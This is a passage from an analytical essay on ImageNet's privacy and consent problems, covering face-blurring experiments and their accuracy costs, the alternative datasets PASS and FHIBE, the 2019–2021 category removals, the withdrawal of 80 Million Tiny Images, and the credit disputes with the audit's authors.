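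They are most doubtful about replacement. They ask whether only rich institutions could then afford image datasets, and whether the people selling their pictures would mostly be poor. The only drawback they note in the other proposals is that work on synthetic images is at an early stage.

These alternatives have drawbacks. Prabhu and Birhane argue elsewhere in the audit that art made with a model is tainted by any non-consensual photographs used to train it. By that argument, computer-generated training pictures have the same problem, although hand-drawn sketches may not. A review board would have asked the ImageNet team about consent, but might not have foreseen that a search for swimsuits would return covert photographs. An audit card warns users about faults without correcting them, and it can contain mistakes, such as the incorrect total of 62 pictures on the audit's own example card.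 If a search service drops someone from its index, their picture stays in the dataset.

### How the ImageNet team marked the faces

The ImageNet team's study of face obfuscation appeared as a preprint in 2021 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. The final version credits the audit for the idea. VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact* covered an earlier dispute over credit.

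To find the faces, Yang and colleagues first ran Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face detector, on all 1,431,093 pictures, which took a day and cost about $1,500. Mechanical Turk workers then corrected the detector's boxes, moving misplaced ones, deleting those on animals and drawing new ones around missed faces. Each task had 50 pictures, including three in which the team already knew where the faces were and showed wrong boxes on purpose. A worker who failed to correct these lost a "life", and after losing two had to start again from the first picture.

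This produced a human-checked count of 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures. The workers were worth the extra cost because a missed face leaves someone identifiable, and detectors miss some groups of people more often than others. In the graduate students' check of 1,000 pictures, the workers' corrections reduced the number of missed faces from 43 to 19.

The team also asked the workers to draw boxes around anything "not safe for work", such as nudity or violence, and let them decide what counted. This was close to the ethical check that Prabhu and Birhane had proposed, and the workers found little. They drew such boxes on 25 of the 1,350 training and validation pictures in the bikini category. The audit had listed 24 pictures from the same category, but Yang and colleagues do not say whether the two sets overlap.

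This was a weak test of the proposal. The instructions did not mention covert photography, so a worker could follow them and still approve a secretly taken picture of a sunbather in a swimsuit. The three test pictures also checked only faces, so workers could ignore the rest of the instructions and still pass. The team could test the proposal better by asking workers directly about signs of covert photography and including some known examples, but it would then have to show them abusive pictures.

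### What obscuring the faces cost in accuracy

Yang and colleagues made two altered versions of the dataset. In one, they covered each face with a plain grey box. In the other, they used Gaussian blurring, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. They enlarged every box by a tenth of its diagonal on each side and blurred more strongly in pictures with larger faces. To avoid hard edges, they blurred the outline of the boxes as well and mixed the two pictures:

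new picture = *M* × blurred picture + (1 − *M*) × original picture

Here *M* is close to 1 inside a box and falls gradually to 0 outside it.

They then trained 15 kinds of neural network on the original, blurred and covered pictures, and tested each network on the same kind of pictures it was trained on. They repeated every run three times. The table gives the losses in accuracy in percentage points. Top-1 accuracy, unlike the contest's top-5 measure, counts only a network's first guess.

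| | Accuracy with original pictures | Average loss, blurred | Average loss, covered | Largest loss, blurred | Largest loss, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 70.0% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Top-5 | 89.1% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Published figures for the loss of accuracy differ. The abstract of the final paper gives a maximum of 1.0%, which is true only of top-5 accuracy. The project page by Yang and colleagues still gives 0.68, which fits the largest top-5 loss from blurring alone.

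The loss in accuracy is small by either figure. A top-5 loss of 0.4 points means about 200 more mistakes on the 50,000 validation pictures. By comparison, replacing ResNet101, a standard network, with the smaller ResNet50 lowers accuracy by 1.1 points.

Losses were larger than average for objects that people hold or wear near the face. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. In these categories, faces overlapped between a quarter and a third of the object, so blurring the face blurred that part of the object too. The blurred version is therefore a poor choice for training a program to recognise masks.

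Some large changes in top-1 accuracy mean little. With blurred pictures, accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although most pictures of either breed contain no human face. The breeds look so alike that a network's choice between them is almost arbitrary, and the networks trained on blurred pictures happened to label more of the dogs "husky". Top-5 accuracy, which allows both answers, barely changed.

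A program in use will process images of people whose faces are not blurred, so the team also used the original pictures to test networks trained on blurred ones. Top-5 accuracy fell by an average of 0.67 points.

Yang and colleagues also used the networks as a starting point for four other tasks:

- For recognising objects and scenes, networks that had started with blurred or covered pictures did about as well as the others.
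- For locating objects, the three versions scored 79.4, 79.3 and 79.4, and blurring did not make the network worse at finding people.
- For describing faces (whether somebody is smiling, for example), the results were erratic. AlexNet scored 55.5 after training on the originals and 50.7 after training on blurred pictures, but ResNet50 went from 42.8 to 50.9.

Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining a network on obscured images works as well as pretraining it on the originals. Their results support this well for the first three tasks. On the face task, the average over eight networks is slightly higher with blurring (53.6 against 53.1), but only because ResNet50 did worse after pretraining on the originals than with no pretraining. Without ResNet50, the average is slightly higher with the originals, so the experiment rules out a large loss from blurring but not a modest one.

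All 15 networks were also convolutional, whereas many newer systems are vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) summarises earlier research in which anonymisation affected convolutional networks less than transformers. The loss on ImageNet could therefore be larger for newer networks.

Researchers are still working on the trade-off. *Unsafe2Safe* (2026) applies the harder test, training on anonymised pictures and testing on originals, to captioning and answering questions about pictures as well as classification. Its classification experiments start from networks already trained on ImageNet, so research on anonymisation can depend on the dataset whose privacy problems prompted the ImageNet team's study.

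### What a blurred face leaves in the picture

Blurring makes it harder, but not impossible, for a stranger to recognise somebody. Yang and colleagues say that it gives no formal guarantee of privacy, because height and clothing can also identify a person, and they worry that people will assume otherwise. In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) add that a search engine can sometimes lead from a blurred copy to the original picture, and that under European law a blurred photograph remains personal data if its subject is still recognisable.

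Blurring may also be partly reversible. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of obscuring faces and found that Gaussian blurring, the most popular, was the least private. The paper's attack on blurring assumes detailed knowledge of how the picture was blurred, so it shows the worst case. Dividing the face into coarse blocks, each a single colour, gave better privacy but slightly lower accuracy. Replacing the face with a plain box was safest, since nothing remains to recover.

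This is a good reason to prefer the ImageNet team's grey boxes to its blurring. The boxes reduce top-5 accuracy by about 0.3 points more than blurring does, which seems a small loss. The team chose simple methods over ones with calculable privacy guarantees, such as the one Prabhu and Birhane had suggested, partly because such guarantees can make a dataset less useful.

No method of hiding faces deals with the voyeurism. A photograph taken up a woman's skirt may not show her face at all, and blurring would then change nothing. A covert picture of a sunbather still shows her body after her face is blurred, and people can still look at her in a way she never agreed to. Blurring protects her from strangers who want to identify her, which matters because Prabhu and Birhane easily identified women in such pictures. But it does not undo what the photographer did or give her a say in how others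 use the picture. Blurring is therefore a poor substitute for deleting the pictures on the audit's list. It makes more sense for somebody who happens to be sitting in a barber's chair, where the main risk is that others will recognise them.

### PASS: a training set without people

In 2021, Asano and colleagues published PASS ("Pictures without humAns for Self-Supervision"), a dataset intended to replace ImageNet-1K for pretraining neural networks. It avoids the problem of consent by leaving people out.

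Asano and colleagues started from a public collection of 100 million Flickr pictures and kept the 17 million whose owners allowed any reuse with attribution. Prabhu and Birhane had objected that such licences cover copyright but not the privacy of the people shown. That objection is much weaker for pictures that show nobody. Asano's team discarded damaged and blank files and used software to remove pictures with people, which left 6 million. They took at most 80 pictures from each photographer and drew a random sample. Paid annotators then spent three weeks looking for remaining people, body parts, names, number plates and offensive content, and flagged about 2% of the pictures. The finished set has 1,440,191 pictures.

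PASS has no labels and was collected without search engines, so it contains none of WordNet's insulting terms and no pictures returned by a search for a word like "bikini". Networks can learn from it by self-supervision, in which the training task comes from the pictures themselves, such as telling whether two altered crops come from the same photograph.

The table compares networks trained this way on three sets of pictures. The middle column is for ImageNet-1K after Asano and colleagues used software to remove the pictures with people.

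| Later task | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-1K without people | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising places | 50.1 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Identifying plant specimens | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| Locating objects | 38.7 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| Estimating human poses | 65.0 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Recognising ten common kinds of object | 91.6 | 90.7 | 81.0 |
| Recognising ImageNet-1K's categories | 67.5 | 65.6 | 59.5 |

PASS matched or beat ImageNet on several tasks. It came close even on human poses, because the later training for that task included images of people. It did much worse on the last two tasks. Asano and colleagues attribute the gap on common objects to the overlap between those objects and ImageNet's categories.

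Removing pictures with people did more harm to conventional training with labels. When Asano and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-1K's labels, removing these pictures reduced its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 76.3% to 69.1%. Blurring faces had reduced a similar network's accuracy by about half a percentage point. Removal leaves some categories, such as bridegroom, with hardly any pictures, so a dataset with ImageNet-1K's categories cannot simply exclude people.

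A network cannot learn about people from PASS alone, and PASS cannot be used to test accuracy because it has no labels. Asano and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The dataset is also geographically biased, since many of its pictures come from the United States, Europe and Japan.

### FHIBE: paid pictures with consent

Some programs have to work on people, so they need photographs of people. Sony AI, Sony's research division, set out to collect them with consent. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 adults in 81 countries and areas, and is meant to test whether programs work equally well for different groups.

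The FHIBE dataset combines several of the audit's remedies. An outside review board approved the project before collection began. Everyone pictured signed a consent form and received at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment was 12 times that. Staff checked every picture for offensive content. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes the dataset's purpose, faults and risks, much like an audit card.

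Participants can also withdraw at any time and keep the money, an arrangement that the people pictured in ImageNet never had. When someone withdraws, Sony publishes a new version without their pictures and tells registered users to delete the old one, though it cannot undo research or software that already relied on those pictures.

Sony used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates, then checked the results by hand. It chose this over blurring because tattoos or birthmarks can identify somebody whose face is hidden. The changes affected about 10% of the pictures and made no significant difference to the test results. The generator was a version of Stable Diffusion, a model trained on pictures from the web, so the project still partly depended on scraped photographs.

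Paying participants meant that people could earn money by submitting somebody else's photographs, so a signed form does not prove that the person in the picture signed it. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 pictures they suspected of being submitted this way. They then searched the web for pictures of 400 of the remaining participants and found 14 of them, which suggests that about 3.5% of those remaining were suspect. The true rate of fraud could be lower, since a picture on the web may be the participant's own. The researchers removed those 14 participants as well, but had not searched as thoroughly for everyone else.

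The results also bear on Prabhu and Birhane's question about who would sell their pictures. In FHIBE, 71.5% of the pictures came from lower-middle-income economies and 11.5% from high-income ones. In COCO, a widely used dataset of web photographs, an estimated 89.1% came from high-income economies. Part of this difference was deliberate, because Sony wanted a diverse set, but Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that African and Asian ancestries were over-represented compared with the plan. This looks like the pattern that Prabhu and Birhane feared. It is harder to say whether it is unfair. The pay was good by local standards and the participants had a choice, but a large payment can be difficult for a poor person to refuse.

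FHIBE cannot replace ImageNet. Its terms forbid using it to train models, except to detect or reduce bias. Its pictures are less varied than those in web collections, with people usually centred and close to the camera, so models often score better on it. It is also less than 1% of the size of ImageNet-1K.

The cost of Sony's dataset gives a rough idea of what replacement would cost. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and rejected most of them, so each one it kept cost about $30. Checking, legal work and software added about $450,000, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $30 a picture, replacing every ImageNet-1K picture with a face would cost over $7 million, replacing all the pictures in the five clothing categories about $200,000, and replacing the 61 pictures on the audit's list less than $2,000. People might ask for more to pose in underwear,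 and the fixed costs would be high for so few pictures. Even so, money is a much stronger objection to rebuilding ImageNet-1K than to replacing its worst pictures.

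## The removals of 2019 to 2021 and why they were disputed

Researchers mostly offered blurred or paid-for pictures alongside ImageNet, while the ImageNet team's main change to the dataset itself was to delete part of it. Between January 2019 and March 2021, the team took most of ImageNet offline, announced that it would remove about half of the pictures in the people categories, and then released a version that left out nearly nine tenths of them. Critics still objected because they thought the team had left the worst pictures in place, had not credited the people who found the problems, and had deleted data without explaining why.

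### From disabled downloads to a filtered dataset

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | The ImageNet team disables downloads of ImageNet-21K |
| 12 September 2019 | Crawford and Paglen's exhibition opens in Milan |
| 17 September 2019 | The team announces the removal of 600,040 pictures |
| 10 October 2019 | The team updates ImageNet-1K's test pictures |
| 13 October 2019 | The team promises further changes by the end of the year |
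| June 2020 | Prabhu and Birhane post the audit, and the curators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdraw it |
| 11 March 2021 | The team announces the filtered ImageNet-21K and a face-blurred ImageNet-1K |
| 15 March 2021 | Birhane and Prabhu accuse the team of erasing its critics' work |

In January 2019 the pictures in the people categories stopped loading on ImageNet's website. Crawford and Paglen write that the site displayed a maintenance notice, and that its search function later returned only categories from the ImageNet Challenge. They count 1.2 million missing pictures, about the number in the people categories. But the ImageNet team had disabled downloads of everything outside ImageNet-1K. That was almost 13 million pictures, most of them filed under animals, plants and objects.

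Yang and colleagues explained this eight months later, in their post of 17 September 2019, while ImageNet Roulette was going viral. They wrote that they had disabled the downloads while they studied the people categories, and that they would now remove the 1,593 categories with unsafe wording and the 600,040 pictures in them. The paper describing this work was still being peer reviewed, so they announced the results before the details were public.

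In a note added to the post on 13 October, the team said it had also been "addressing potentially questionable photos", blurring faces and updating the data for the ImageNet Challenge. It said it planned to release the first changes by the end of 2019. The filtered dataset came out more than 14 months after that deadline. The team did not mention restoring the full download any earlier in its statements, so researchers without their own copy probably had no access to ImageNet-21K for about 26 months.

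### How much the team removed

The published figures for the removal differ, partly because the plan grew.

| Source of the figure | Categories removed | Pictures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of September 2019 | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Notice of March 2021 | 2,702 | not given |
| Difference between the Fall 2011 and Winter 2021 versions | 2,674 | about 1.04 million |

The announcement covered only categories with offensive or sensitive wording. The team later also dropped safe categories that people found hard to visualize, which removed another 443,547 pictures and brought the total to 1,043,587. The 600,000 reported in the press was less than three fifths of that total. Barber reported in September 2019 that the new version would keep fewer than half of the pictures of people. It kept about 11% of the pictures in the people categories.

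Some of the confusion came from the critics. In a statement that Ruiz quotes, Crawford and Paglen said that the team would remove half of the 1.5 million images in the people categories. The team did plan to remove half at that time, but the categories held 1,177,284 images.

The sizes of the two versions show that the notice's figure of 2,702 removed categories is 28 too high. The threshold for imageability might explain the gap, though this is only a guess. The team kept safe categories with a score of 4 or more, which left 158. If 28 of these scored exactly 4, someone counting only scores above 4 would have found 130 categories to keep and 2,702 to remove.

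The team removed about 12% of the categories and 7% of the pictures in ImageNet-21K. About 13.15 million pictures remained, so researchers could use the dataset as before for most purposes.

### Why the curators withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images

The curators of another dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, went much further. It contained 79.3 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. Antonio Torralba and Bill Freeman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Rob Fergus of New York University had begun it in 2006. They took nouns from WordNet, as the ImageNet team later did, and automatically downloaded the pictures that search engines returned for each one. Some of the nouns were insults, which became categories as they did in ImageNet.

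In the audit, Prabhu and Birhane published some of these labels with the number of pictures under each. VentureBeat reported that nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the N-word, and that other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". It also reported that the dataset contained photographs taken up women's skirts, but it seems to have confused the dataset with ImageNet-1K, where the audit found such photographs.

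On 29 June 2020, within a week of the preprint, the three curators published a letter on MIT's website. They apologised, took the dataset offline for good, and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Fox News quoted the letter at length. In it the curators blamed the offensive labels on an automated procedure that had copied 53,464 nouns directly from WordNet. (The audit's data file lists 75,846 categories, and neither source explains the difference.)

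The curators gave two main reasons for withdrawing the whole dataset instead of only the offensive categories. First, as Gizmodo summarised it, the dataset was too large and its pictures too small for anybody to inspect them by hand and guarantee that all the offensive content was gone. The curators also wrote that such material "alienates an important part of our community" and contributes to harmful biases in systems trained on it.

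The small size of the pictures is a better argument than their number. One person looking at two pictures a second would need about 15 months without a break to see all 79.3 million, but the work could be shared. The workers who checked ImageNet's candidate pictures had gone through twice as many. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, though, is about as detailed as a small computer icon, and no amount of work would let a reviewer tell whether the woman in it knew she was being photographed.

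The curators of Tiny Images could easily have deleted only the slurs, because the dataset used the same dictionary as ImageNet, whose team had already published the identification numbers of its 1,593 unsafe categories. Prabhu and Birhane had recommended removing the offensive nouns, as the ImageNet team planned to do, and had not called for the whole dataset to be withdrawn. But offensive pictures can also be filed under harmless nouns, and the curators had no way to find those.

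ImageNet would also fail the same standard, since its team did not inspect the 13 million pictures it kept. But those pictures are large enough to inspect, so the team had less reason to withdraw them all and more reason to inspect them. Withdrawing Tiny Images was also less disruptive than withdrawing ImageNet would have been. VentureBeat counted over 1,700 citations for Tiny Images and nearly 17,000 for ImageNet.

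The audit clearly prompted the withdrawal. Science Foundation Ireland (2020) called the decision "a direct result" of the research in a press release, *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library*. The foundation had helped fund the audit, so it had an interest in the claim, but the curators also said that the audit had alerted them to the problems. Prabhu and Birhane themselves write that the withdrawal was a response to press coverage of the preprint, so the publicity may have mattered as much as the findings.

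### The pictures in ImageNet-1K

The ImageNet team filtered the people categories of ImageNet-21K, but the 61 pictures on the audit's list are in ImageNet-1K. The team stated in its March 2021 notice that the update did not affect the 1,000 categories used in the Challenge. They were unaffected because the team had reviewed only people categories and the three in ImageNet-1K had all passed, not because it had deliberately exempted them.

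Alexander Wong of the University of Waterloo, who later co-wrote *Auditing ImageNet*, told Barber in September 2019 that the removal was a good start, but hoped the team would look beyond the people categories. Wong said that about 15% of the other pictures also contained people, and that biases from these were more likely to end up in widely used models because most models were trained on ImageNet-1K.

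The team agreed in principle, and in their post Yang and colleagues expected filtering the other categories to be "simpler and more efficient". Nine months later, Prabhu and Birhane made the request specific, writing that they "strongly advocate" removing the four kinds of picture on their paper's list from ImageNet-1K.

The notice leaves open whether the team removed the pictures on the audit's list, because a team can delete a picture without changing its category. The October 2019 note about "potentially questionable photos" could also suggest that the team had dealt with some of them. But the other published evidence makes it unlikely that the team removed the listed pictures.

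ImageNet's page about the Challenge records only one change to the pictures, an update to the test set on 10 October 2019, and gives no reason for it. The update seems to have been a technical repair unrelated to the note, which came three days later. The documentation for TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, describes the update as a patch that overwrites "just a few images", and Hugging Face describes such a patch as a fix for corrupted test pictures. The update also came eight months before the audit, whose list contains only training and validation pictures.

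The size of the dataset has not changed either. In June 2026 ImageNet's *Download* page still listed 1,281,167 training and 50,000 validation pictures, the same as before the audit. If the team had deleted the 61 pictures, at least one of these numbers would be lower.

The team does not appear to have left the audit's pictures out of its study of face obfuscation. Yang and colleagues report examining 1,300 training and 50 validation pictures in the bikini category, the most that any category in ImageNet-1K has. Had they deleted the 24 pictures that the audit listed from that category, it would have been 24 short. The study does cover 74 fewer pictures than the official total, at 1,431,093. That gap is close to the audit's 61 pictures, but it must have another explanation.

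It would be odd if the team had replaced every picture without telling anybody, because researchers have compared their results on ImageNet-1K since 2012 and need to know when the pictures change. The team did announce its update to the test set, which involved only a few pictures.

The team did not report withdrawing the audit's pictures in any of its statements about these changes, and the counts suggest that the pictures stayed in the dataset. Prabhu and Birhane say that they alerted ImageNet's curators. In March 2021 Birhane said that they had contacted the curators "numerous times", as quoted in AI Business' *Researchers blur faces in seminal ImageNet dataset; object recognition algorithms maintain accuracy*. The team has not publicly explained why it left the pictures in.

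Any deletion makes new results harder to compare with old ones. This may be why the 61 pictures were not deleted, but it would be a weak defence, because even if all 61 were in the validation set, deleting them would change a program's measured accuracy by at most about 0.12 percentage points. The team was also willing to blur the faces in 17% of the dataset's pictures, a much bigger change.

The team came closest to meeting the request with the blurred version. The workers had marked nudity as well as faces, and the team did not distinguish between the two kinds of box, so the blurring presumably covers both. The team told VentureBeat in March 2021 that it planned to replace the unblurred version with the blurred one. It does not appear to have done so. ImageNet's page about the Challenge lists no data change after October 2019, and the download page describes ImageNet-1K without mentioning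 blurring.

Prabhu and Birhane had supplied a list of the 61 pictures, so one person on the team could have deleted them in an afternoon. This would have been the easiest improvement available, requiring less work than reviewing 2,832 categories or marking 562,626 faces, and it concerned the people with the strongest complaint.

### Who deserves credit for the changes

The first dispute over credit concerned the removal announced in September 2019. Ruiz's article ran under a headline about ImageNet removing 600,000 images "after art project reveals its racist bias", which suggests that ImageNet Roulette forced the decision. The team wrote that the work was "initiated, conceptualized, and executed solely by the above authors" and that the project began on 1 September 2018. The team's post does not mention Crawford, Paglen or ImageNet Roulette.

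The dates mostly support the team's account. The team disabled the downloads in January 2019 and submitted its paper in August, before ImageNet Roulette went viral in September. Five people also could not have graded 2,832 categories, rated their imageability and annotated 13,900 pictures in the week after an exhibition opened.

But "solely" may overstate how separate the two projects were. Crawford and Paglen had been studying image datasets for two years by then, and they thank Olga Russakovsky, one of the five people on the ImageNet team, in their essay, among those who gave feedback, technical support, research contributions or conversation. The acknowledgement shows that the team and its critics knew of each other, but it does not specify what Russakovsky contributed or when, so it cannot show that ideas passed in either direction.

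ImageNet Roulette probably affected when the team spoke and how many people listened. The team had been silent about the missing data for eight months, then published its post five days after the exhibition opened, before its paper was ready. Crawford and Paglen said, fairly, that their project had "achieved its aims" and inspired a public conversation, but they did not claim to have caused the review.

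The second, sharper dispute followed the team's announcement on 11 March 2021 of its blurred version of ImageNet-1K, along with a preprint on face obfuscation. The preprint did not cite Prabhu and Birhane's audit, which had recommended blurring faces and which they had presented at a computer vision conference two months earlier. On the Monday after the announcement, they published a blog post in which, as VentureBeat quotes it, they accused the team of "systematic erasure of related critical work" and suggested that this work had perhaps prompted the team's changes. They also described several attempts to reach the team, and a presentation Prabhu had given in spring 2020 at an event that included Li, held by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

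AI Business quotes a broader charge from Birhane, who said that the preprint "signifies a pattern of erasure of Black women's work". One missing citation does not establish a pattern by this team. Its 2019 post cites three Black women, Buolamwini and Gebru for their work on facial analysis and Safiya Noble for her book on search engines. But Birhane's complaint was about computer vision as a whole, and testing it would require a study of citations across the field.

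The dispute mixes two different accusations. The first is that the team took the idea of blurring from its critics. The team's note of 13 October 2019 is strong evidence against this, since it lists "blurring faces for privacy preservation" as part of the work already under way, months before Prabhu's presentation and the audit. The idea was also not new. Google had blurred faces in Street View by 2009, and the audit itself mentions an earlier image-recognition contest whose organisers had blurred faces.

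Birhane and Prabhu also accused the team of failing to cite relevant work, and on this point they were right. Researchers should cite earlier work on the same problem even when they had the idea independently. It is hard to see how the team could have thought the audit irrelevant, since it examined the same dataset and recommended the same remedy. The audit had also received wide press coverage, and Birhane and Prabhu say they had written to the team about it.

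Russakovsky told WIRED that an updated version of the paper would cite the audit, according to VentureBeat. In the later version, Yang and colleagues credit the audit with discussing the privacy of people in ImageNet and suggesting face obfuscation "as one potential solution", and they cite it again on obscuring nudity. Birhane and Prabhu had also asked the team to cite other critics, including Crawford and Paglen, who made ImageNet Roulette, but the reference list has no entry for them.

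The missing citation also mattered to people who use the dataset. The March 2021 notice says that many people appear in ImageNet-1K incidentally and that their privacy is a concern, but it does not mention that an audit had found voyeuristic and pornographic pictures in the dataset. A citation would have led users to that finding and to a list they could use to clean their own copies. Without it, someone who downloaded ImageNet-1K after reading the notice might reasonably have thought that blurring faces was the only fix the dataset still needed.

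### Deleting data without explanation

Paglen told Barber that he was surprised to see so much of a "historically important database" disappear in January 2019 "without anybody saying anything". Chris Dulhanty, Wong's graduate student and co-author, asked the ImageNet team for data that year and received no reply. He assumed that the ageing website had technical problems, and learned only in September that the team had removed the data as part of a project on bias.

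Crawford and Paglen describe the removal as part of a wave of similar ones. In the first half of 2019, Duke University took down a set of surveillance footage of students, and Microsoft removed MS-Celeb, a collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people. Microsoft said it did so because the research challenge was over, but the removal followed a Financial Times investigation.

They accept that taking such datasets offline deals with the most obvious violations of privacy. But they object that it doesn't stop the datasets from having effects, because many people have already downloaded them and trained systems on them. If such a system later behaves badly, investigators need the training pictures to find out why, and deletion can remove that evidence.

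Crawford and Paglen illustrate what outsiders lose without access by describing a dataset that its makers never released. Researchers led by a doctoral student at Cambridge had trained a drone surveillance system to recognise violence, using 2,000 images of people pretending to punch, stab or strangle each other. Crawford and Paglen point out that nobody outside the project can test whether the system mistakes harmless movements for violence. The example supports their case for access, but its relevance to ImageNet is limited because they do not identify a system in use that was trained on ImageNet's people categories.

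Prabhu and Birhane also favour openness. They recommend a "remove, replace, and open strategy" and argue that outsiders can audit a dataset only if they have access to it. Their audit was possible because the team had left ImageNet-1K online. They contrast ImageNet-1K with JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of more than 300 million pictures that outsiders cannot inspect. Public criticism therefore falls mainly on the datasets whose makers shared them. If every audit ends in deletion, other curators may decide it is safer not to publish.

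This is a real loss, but leaving the data up also did harm. While the old categories for people stayed online, Stanford's website showed photographs of identifiable people under words like "slut" and "loser". These people had no interest in helping researchers study the history of AI, and nobody had asked them to. It was right to remove the pictures from public view first and debate their research value afterwards.

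The team could still have explained on its website in January 2019 that it had withdrawn the data to review offensive labels. That would have been easy to do and exposed nobody. It would also have told people with copies that there was a problem, and answered Dulhanty. Instead, the maintenance message gave the impression of a technical fault. The team did not answer Barber's questions about the decision, but said it would discuss with other researchers whether to make the data available again.

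The team was more open from September 2019 on. It published the identification numbers of the unsafe categories, which anyone can use to look up the words in WordNet, and the imageability ratings of 2,394 categories. Outsiders can use these to check the team's judgements about words, but not to study the pictures, for example to find out whether the people shown under a particular insult were mostly women or mostly Black.

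Crawford and Paglen leave the design of safer access to future work. ImageNet already had part of what was needed, because researchers who want the full dataset must log in and agree to use it only for non-commercial research and education, and Princeton and Stanford can end their access at any time. The team could have kept the removed categories in an archive under stricter terms that admitted people who study datasets but not people who want to train programs. Those admitted might still have exhibited the images without asking the people in them, as Crawford and Paglen, who would have been obvious applicants, had done with the JAFFE photographs of women.

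### The objection to "technical de-biasing"

Crawford and Paglen also doubted that deletion could solve the problem. In a statement quoted by Ruiz, they applauded the ImageNet team for "taking the first step" but questioned how far "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues. They called for a reassessment of how people train AI, whom it harms and what politics are built into it. In their essay, published the same week, they rejected the idea that curators can easily fix a dataset by removing insults or balancing the kinds of people it shows. The ImageNet team was planning to delete offensive terms and let users balance pictures by gender, age or skin colour.

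One of their examples shows how a technical fix can go wrong. Critics had found that IBM's face recognition software often failed on people with darker skin, and the company responded with a dataset called Diversity in Faces. It contained almost a million Flickr photographs, annotated for age, gender and skin colour. IBM's researchers also measured facial symmetry and skull shape, which reminded Crawford and Paglen of nineteenth-century race science. The company had tried to make its software fairer by using photographs of many more people without their knowledge. Prabhu and Birhane report that the dataset has since been deleted.

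The ImageNet team's filter only removed pictures, so it did not have this effect. The team also did not claim to have solved the larger problem. The objection applies better to the planned balancing tool, which required workers to judge strangers' gender and skin colour from photographs.

Paglen went further when speaking to Barber, suggesting that attempts to remove bias may be futile because "there's no such thing as a neutral way of organizing information". Even if he is right about neutrality, deleting offensive categories is not futile. A dataset without the category "slut" still reflects somebody's choices about which words and pictures to include, but it is better than one with it. Removing the category benefited the woman whose photograph the team had filed under it, even if the remaining categories were not neutral.

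The objection is more convincing on consent. The filter tested whether words were offensive and easy to picture, so a photograph could pass it without anyone asking the person shown for consent. The 133,697 pictures that remain in the people categories have acceptable labels, but the team obtained them in the same way as the million it deleted.

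## What the removals left in place

In 2024 Luccioni and Crawford examined the Winter 2021 version of ImageNet-21K, from which the ImageNet team had removed 2,674 people categories. They found pornography, people photographed in their sleep and recognisable children. They also checked which version of the dataset 65 pretrained models were trained on. Only one was trained on the cleaned version, and most of the others were trained on versions that still had the removed categories.

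### The pictures in the remaining people categories

The team's two filters had tested words. Luccioni and Crawford looked at the photographs filed under the 158 words that passed, and they describe these problems:

- "Model" consists almost entirely of stereotypical pictures of sexualised women, many of them pornographic.
- "Sleeper" includes many candid photographs of people asleep on trains, in parks and in bed. Some of its other pictures show animals.
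- "Schoolchild" shows children whose faces are recognisable.
- "Birth" includes a close-up of a woman giving birth and graphic pictures of newborn babies covered in blood.
- "Rapper" contains only Black men, and "legal representative" only men in business suits.

Luccioni and Crawford give no counts for these categories and do not define "pornographic", so they show that such pictures remained but not how many. However, anyone with a copy of the cleaned version can check the examples, which was harder with the labels Crawford and Paglen described in 2019.

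"Sleeper" shows most clearly how a harmless word can collect objectionable pictures. A photograph belongs in the category only if the person in it is asleep, and so unaware of the camera. The volunteers in Prabhu and Birhane's audit often had to guess whether a sunbather knew about the camera, but there is little doubt about a sleeper, unless the person was pretending or had agreed to the photograph beforehand.

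According to Luccioni and Crawford, thousands of the pictures in ImageNet-21K show identifiable people, including minors. The team's face-blurred version covers only ImageNet-1K, so it doesn't protect these people. Luccioni and Crawford pixelated the three pictures they printed in their paper, a precaution that Crawford and Paglen had not taken with the JAFFE photographs in Milan.

Black men clearly dominate the "rapper" category, but Luccioni and Crawford's claim that it shows only Black men is probably too strong. The claim would have to hold for every picture, and they do not explain how they checked. When Yang and colleagues had workers annotate a sample from the category, the workers marked 66.4% as dark-skinned. That figure does not strictly contradict the claim, because skin colour is not the same as race and a worker could have recorded a Black man's skin as medium.

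Some of the surviving categories make little sense as labels for photographs. "Friend" and "stranger" both remain, although most people are friends to some viewers and strangers to others. "President" and "ex-president" also remain. The presidents shown are all American, and those in office at the time, such as George W. Bush, are now ex-presidents. "Captain" appears twice, once for the pilot of an airship and once for an army officer. "Assistant professor" also survived, although Crawford and Paglen had singled it out in 2019.

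### Pictures that stayed under another label

Some pictures in ImageNet-21K appear under more than one category. The Fall 2011 version has about 14.2 million entries but only about 12.8 million different pictures. When the team deleted a category, it deleted only that category's entries, so a picture that also had an entry elsewhere stayed in the dataset. A photograph filed under both "cover girl" and "G-string", for example, stayed under "G-string" after the team deleted "cover girl".

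Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 pictures from 1,424 of the removed categories still in ImageNet. These are only about 2.5% of the roughly one million pictures in the removed categories, but they come from more than half of those categories.

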